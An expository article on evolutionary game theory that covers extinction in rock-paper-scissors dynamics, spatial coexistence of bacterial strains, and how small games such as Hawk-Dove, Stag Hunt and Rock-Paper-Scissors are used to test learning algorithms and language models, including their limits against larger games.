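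Extinction by chance takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the population size N. In one generation, chance changes each strategy's share by about 1/√N. These changes partly cancel out, so after t generations they add up to about √(t/N), and the shares have drifted far once t is comparable with N. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) gives the same scaling for the average extinction time.

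Extinction comes sooner if losses are larger than wins, because the population spirals outward, and later if wins are larger, because the population is pulled towards equal thirds. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated games with equal and unequal wins and losses under three processes to measure how extinction times depend on population size.

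### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

Space can keep all three types alive. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer because making the toxin slows the producer's growth.

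The researchers grew the strains together in three ways for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations:

- On undisturbed plates, they transferred the bacteria to a fresh plate each day by pressing them onto velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. All three strains survived in large numbers.
- In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and the toxin producer fell below detectable levels, leaving the resistant strain.
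- On mixed plates, the researchers pressed each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which broke up the patches. The result was almost the same as in the flasks.

The mixed plates are the most informative comparison because they rule out the difference between growing in liquid and growing on a solid surface as the explanation. Photographs of the undisturbed plates showed the resistant strain advancing into patches of the toxin producer, and the toxin producer advancing into patches of the sensitive strain. A strain could therefore lose ground in one place while gaining it in another.

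Random drift probably didn't cause the extinctions in the flasks. Bacterial populations are so large that drift would need far more than 66 generations to eliminate a strain. Drift also would not keep favouring the resistant strain, which survived in repeat runs with other starting mixtures too. More probably, mixing exposed the whole sensitive strain to the toxin, and the resistant strain then outgrew the toxin producer. The researchers stopped after a week because new resistant mutants were appearing, so the experiment does not show how long the three strains could coexist.

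### How much movement is too much?

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, looked for how much movement it takes to destroy this coexistence. Each site of their simulated lattice is empty or holds an individual of one of three types. An individual can kill a neighbour of the type it beats, reproduce into an empty neighbouring site, or move, either into an empty neighbouring site or by swapping places with a neighbour. Without space, the shares of the three types in this model swing more and more widely.

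Mobility is M = 2ε/N, where ε is the rate of changing places and N is the number of sites. It is proportional to the fraction of the lattice that an individual typically explores in one unit of time. When killing and reproduction both happen at a rate of 1, the critical mobility is (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. On a lattice of 200 by 200 sites, this corresponds to an ε of about 9.

Below the critical value of the mobility M, the types keep replacing one another in rotating spirals. The distance between the arms of a spiral grows with the square root of M. Above the critical value, the spirals no longer fit on the lattice and two types die out, with each type equally likely to survive. The transition becomes sharper as the lattice grows, which is good evidence that it isn't just an artifact of small simulations.

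For bacteria on a dish 10 centimetres across, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can exceed 1,000, while firmer agar slows it considerably, so it should be possible to test the prediction by varying the agar's firmness. *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2026) reports that the threshold falls as interactions among three or more individuals become stronger.

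### The number of neighbours

In *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) calculated how evolutionary stability depends on k, the number of neighbours each individual has. In their model, links are random, payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, and each newborn replaces a random neighbour of its parent. They also assume that the type of an individual's neighbour depends only on the individual's own type, not on the types of that individual's other neighbours.

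They call a type stable if its members have higher fitness than each mutant type and each mutant type is less likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. They examined populations of 11 to 200, with k ranging from 3 to one less than the population size. Each population started with nine mutants of one type and one of another.

A type's payoff against itself matters more when individuals have few neighbours, because offspring live next to their parents. If each individual has k neighbours, even a member of a very rare type has on average k/(k − 1) neighbours of its own type. That is half of its neighbours when k is 3, but only about 1 per cent when k is 100.

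In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 8, a rare Hawk with four neighbours earns about 1.3 in total, because it often fights other Hawks, while a Dove surrounded by Doves earns 4. With eight neighbours, the Hawk earns 10.3 and the Dove 8. By the formulas for a single mutant, a population of 100 Doves is stable with up to six neighbours. These formulas overstate the population's stability, because a Hawk mainly displaces the Doves next to it, which earn less than the average Dove. Under the paper's equation for the average change in shares, rare Hawks spread in a large population when k, the number of neighbours, is above four.

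In Stag Hunt, the same formulas generalise the one-third law. Selection favours a lone stag hunter in a large population if s is greater than 3k/(k + 1), which approaches the earlier threshold of 3 as k grows. In a population of 100 with s = 2.5, selection favours the stag hunter only when everyone has five neighbours or fewer.

Dubey and Chakraborty found three similar changes in games with three actions:

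- In a coordination game, only the action with the highest payoff against itself remains stable when k is low enough.
- In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper can be stable when k is low. This is for a version in which Paper earns more against itself than the other two actions do, so it does not apply to the ordinary game.
- In Hawk-Dove with owners and intruders, the convention of playing Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder stops being stable when k is below a critical value.

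The last result probably depends on the number of mutants. With the payoffs used earlier for owners and intruders, the convention is stable against both Hawk and Dove at every k under the formulas for a single mutant. Ten mutants are 5 per cent of a population of 200, but in a population of 11 they leave one individual following the convention.

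## What small test games can and cannot show about larger ones

Real conflicts and joint projects usually offer more than two or three actions. Researchers test learners on games this small because they can work out the right answer in advance, see at once when a learner misses it, and run many learners with little computing power. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 6, a third of a population's moves should be Hawk. When a LOLA learner playing a copy of itself ended up playing Hawk 70 per cent of the time, the learning rule was clearly at fault. Nobody knows the equilibrium of chess, so a draw between two chess programs could mean that both played perfectly or that their mistakes cancelled out.

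| Game | Known answer | Failure that the game makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | A share V/C of Hawks in one population, or one Hawk and one Dove in a lasting pair | Too many fights, because neither side backs down |
| Stag Hunt | Everyone is best off if all hunt stag | Play settles, but on Hare |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Each action a third of the time, in no pattern | Play keeps cycling, or an opponent can predict it |

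A learner can avoid one of these failures and still have another. LOLA, for example, reached Stag but fought too much in Hawk-Dove. Small games also allow comparison with human results. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses 15 Rock-Paper-Scissors programs that 411 people had already played against, making 129,087 choices.

### Stag Hunt on a grid

Researchers can enlarge a test game by keeping its payoff table but making players work to carry out their actions. DeepMind did this in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). In its Stag Hunt, players walk around a grid and pick up green objects, which stand for stag, or red ones, which stand for hare. When two players meet, the program uses what each is carrying to reward them according to the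 Stag Hunt table. A player with three green objects and one red one counts as playing Stag with probability 75 per cent. Melting Pot also includes a Chicken world and a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors called Running with Scissors.

After training, researchers test the learners by placing them among strangers with fixed habits and measuring the learners' average reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes several such groups for Stag Hunt. Some always hunt stag, so a newcomer should do the same. Others start with Stag but switch permanently to Hare after a partner hunts hare once, or twice in a more forgiving group. In a mixed group of pure stag hunters and pure hare hunters, the newcomer does best by identifying the stag hunters and seeking them out. *RPM* (2022) tests one learner alongside seven pretrained players.

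These tests let players choose whom to meet, which random pairing does not. But a low score is harder to interpret than in the original game, because the learner may have misjudged its partners or may be bad at finding green objects.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors against 43 programs

Repeating Rock-Paper-Scissors against varied opponents also makes it a larger game. A player who chooses at random only breaks even on average, even against a program that always plays Rock. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses the repeated game as a test, with 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one.

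A player's aggregate score is its average result against all 43 programs minus its average loss to the program that beats it most heavily. To do well, a player has to find patterns in its opponents' moves without showing any that they can use.

| Player | Average result | Worst average loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255 | 5 | 250 |
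| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs (2023) | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla, a language model (2023) | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Best learner trained only against its own kind (2023) | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Gemma 3, a language model (2026) | 193 | 67 | 126 |
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Random choice | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The random player's loss of 9 is noise. A Q-learner that remembered the last ten rounds scored almost the same as the random player, so it was safe but had learned nothing useful about its opponents.

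Iocaine Powder uses several methods to predict the opponent's next move. For each, it also considers that the opponent may be predicting Iocaine Powder's reply, and then plays whatever would have worked best so far. Greenberg extends this with better ways of matching the current situation to the past. No learner in the 2023 study outperformed these two hand-written programs, although PopRL came close by training against the same 43 opponents it later faced in the test.

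When Lanctot and colleagues trained another learner on all 43 programs, it averaged about 220, but when they trained it on 33 and tested it on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130. Even within one three-action game, much of what a learner learns may apply only to opponents it trained against.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write whole programs for the game. At each step they gave the model the best programs so far and had it write one to beat them. Their best method scored 122, well below the 2023 scores. One of the programs averaged 238 against the 43 opponents, which would have put it third by that measure. It combines 32 predictors and gives far more weight to those that have recently been right. But the researchers chose it after seeing its results against the same opponents, so this figure is less reliable than the method's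 average.

A more powerful search made the programs harder to exploit but lowered their average result to 50. As the search improved, weak opponents dropped out of training, so the programs could no longer learn how to exploit mistakes. The strongest language models have improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores are poor evidence of what newer ones could do.

### Can language models mix?

Perfect play in Rock-Paper-Scissors requires randomness, and language models are bad at it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a lopsided version of Matching Pennies. The Row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the Column player chooses Left or Right. Payoffs are in units of a base prize, with Row's payoff listed first.

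| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row should play Top half the time, however large k is, because Row has to keep Column from gaining by favouring one side and Column's payoffs do not depend on k. Column should play Left with probability 1/k. At k = 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies when they reasoned before answering. People in an earlier experiment chose Top 96 per cent of the time. A Column player who expects this can always play Right and earn almost 2, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

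At k = 2, the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Because Foster had listed each action first equally often, the models chose Top about half the time, which made them seem to mix well. Similarly, a population of half Hawks and half Doves can look, on average, like one in which every member chooses by tossing a coin.

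None of the models reliably followed even a stated probability without a random number generator. With a generator, they followed stated probabilities closely, but most remained exploitable in the game because they still chose the wrong probabilities. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports more success with a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and derive its move from it. The model's average score against ten strong Rock-Paper-Scissors programs was then close to zero, which is as well as random play can do. Foster's prompts gave no method for producing randomness, so the two results are compatible.

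### Language models in Stag Hunt and Chicken

Most tests of language models have an already trained model choose a move. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* is closer to the rest of this subject because its models learn during the experiment. The paper trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, on repeated games of 20 rounds. In some pairs, both copies were naive learners. In others, one was a "shaper", which updated only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn how its behaviour changed the partner's.

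Having a shaper in the pair raised both players' payoffs in Stag Hunt, but only the shaper's in Chicken. In Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of naive pairs ended at Hare, with an average payoff of 1.30. With a shaper, every pair ended at Stag and both players earned about 3.96. In Chicken, each naive pair settled with one player swerving and the other driving straight on, for an average payoff of 2. The shaper always drove straight on, earning 2.98 while its partner earned 1.01.

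Such results are easy to misread, as a control experiment shows. The researchers gave one naive Chicken player extra information about past rounds, and it got the better outcome in 80 per cent of runs. But when they changed the letters that stood for its opponent's two actions, it got the worse outcome every time. The new letters had changed how often the opponent swerved before training, and this decided which player gave way. The shaper still won against that opponent. These results come from one small model and fixed pairs, so they do not show what shapers would do in a population whose members keep changing partners.

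Already trained models can coordinate without further learning if they know they are playing copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that this was the case and had them play one-round games with no communication. On a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium in which all players behave alike and 1 is the best joint outcome, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game. Two much smaller models scored 0.7 to 0.9 in Stag Hunt, which requires players to choose alike, as copies that reason alike tend to do. In games where the copies had to choose differently from each other, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5.

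The study also varied the size of the games. In two-player games, scores stayed about as high when the number of actions rose from two to ten, but in games between teams of two or three players, they fell sharply when the number of actions rose from two to three. Scores fell least in the team game most like Stag Hunt, in which both teams had to reach a target, but even there the range dropped from 0.06 to 0.59 with two actions to −0.02 to 0.24 with three. This is direct evidence that adding players can matter more than adding actions, but it is not conclusive, because the team games had different payoffs and the two strongest models did not play them.

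Results also depend on how researchers describe the game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models hunted stag at high rates unless they were told the other player was unlike them. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which presents the games as high-stakes stories, 15 models often failed to coordinate in Stag Hunt, though both players cooperated in 77 per cent of Chicken cases. Both studies order the payoffs the same way, so a payoff table alone does not predict what a language model will do.

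The behaviour of last year's model does not reliably predict that of its successor. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Their coordination scores were all between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, so the game evidently distinguishes finished language models very well, even though it distinguishes learning rules poorly. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's.

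### Games with fifty actions

The strongest reason to doubt small games is that larger ones may behave in ways that small ones cannot. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011, final version 2013), Galla and Farmer studied two players with 50 actions each. They drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned by a form of experience-weighted attraction. They varied how long the players remembered past payoffs and how far one player's gain was the other's loss.

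Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. When payoffs were unrelated and memories long, it usually cycled or became chaotic. The chaos could be high-dimensional, so that an action was common for a while and then almost vanished, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* reports only low-dimensional chaos with two actions. An observer with enough data can forecast low-dimensional chaos in the short term, but high-dimensional chaos looks like noise. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games therefore cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

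In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated that for games with very many actions, the range of conditions in which play always reaches a single resting point shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. They had to rely mainly on calculation because a game with ten players and ten actions each already has a hundred billion payoffs.

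Adding players to this model is different from enlarging a population, because each player has a separate payoff table covering every combination of actions. In a Hawk-Dove population, everyone plays the same two-player game, and only the overall share of Hawks affects what a player can expect. Increasing the population from 200 to 200,000 makes that share steadier. The result is therefore a serious concern for games between many distinct players, but not for large populations playing a small game. Randomly drawn payoffs may also be a poor guide to real games, which usually have some structure.

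Chaos doesn't require a large game either, since Bielawski and colleagues found it with only two routes.

### A three-action game with no steady path to equilibrium

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning rule of a very general kind can work in every game. These rules involve no chance, change play continuously with the starting point, and never move players away from a Nash equilibrium. The rule must also make steady progress, so that some quantity falls along every path until the players reach equilibrium. That quantity must be the same throughout any connected set of equilibria.

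Their counterexample is a symmetric game no larger than Rock-Paper-Scissors.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed ring, but the set of all possible policies for the two players has no hole in it. If learning made steady progress toward the equilibria from every starting point, it would continuously squeeze that whole set into a thin tube around the ring. The tube has a hole, and continuous squeezing cannot create one, so such steady progress is impossible.

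The theorem proves less than its usual summary, that some games have no dynamics leading to equilibrium from every starting point. Suppose the rim of a disc consists of equilibria, and every point inside moves straight up until it reaches the rim. Every path then ends at an equilibrium. But a tiny push inward from the bottom of the rim sends play to the top, and no quantity can fall along that path and also be equal at both ends. Milionis and colleagues therefore do not count this as convergence.

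The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance, or games whose equilibria are isolated points, as they are in Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt and Rock-Paper-Scissors. For such games the paper gives a rule that works: pick one equilibrium and move directly toward it. This is easy in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the equilibrium is one third of each move. In a large game the players would first have to find an equilibrium, and all known methods can take exponentially long. A learner's success in the three test games therefore doesn't guarantee that any practical version of it will settle in other games.

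### Small games inside large ones

Defenders of small games can argue that large games are partly built out of them. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write any symmetric two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions as a sum of copies of one simple cyclic game. In that game, each action is a point on a plane, and its payoff against another depends on their distances from the centre and the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly around a circle give Rock-Paper-Scissors. A game with 50 actions needs at most 25 copies. Written this way, the replicator equation becomes a set of linked oscillators.

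People also produce cycles like those of Rock-Paper-Scissors in larger games. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups played a game in which a player scores by being exactly one step ahead of others around a ring of choices. The groups kept cycling, although the players were reasoning about each other and not just reacting to the last round. Larger games can also have the coordination problem found in Stag Hunt. Sanders and colleagues report that when players have long memories and their interests mostly agree, large random games have many stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on where they start.

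The reply works best when players inside the smaller game have no profitable way out of it. Biggar and Papadimitriou's cycles with no exits attract play whatever the exact payoffs. Otherwise, one extra action can change the outcome. Adding Retaliator to Hawk-Dove creates a second stable outcome in which nobody plays Hawk. In Golman's five-action game, the disastrous action soon disappears, but it first helps determine which of the others takes over, so studying only the surviving actions would not be enough to predict the result.
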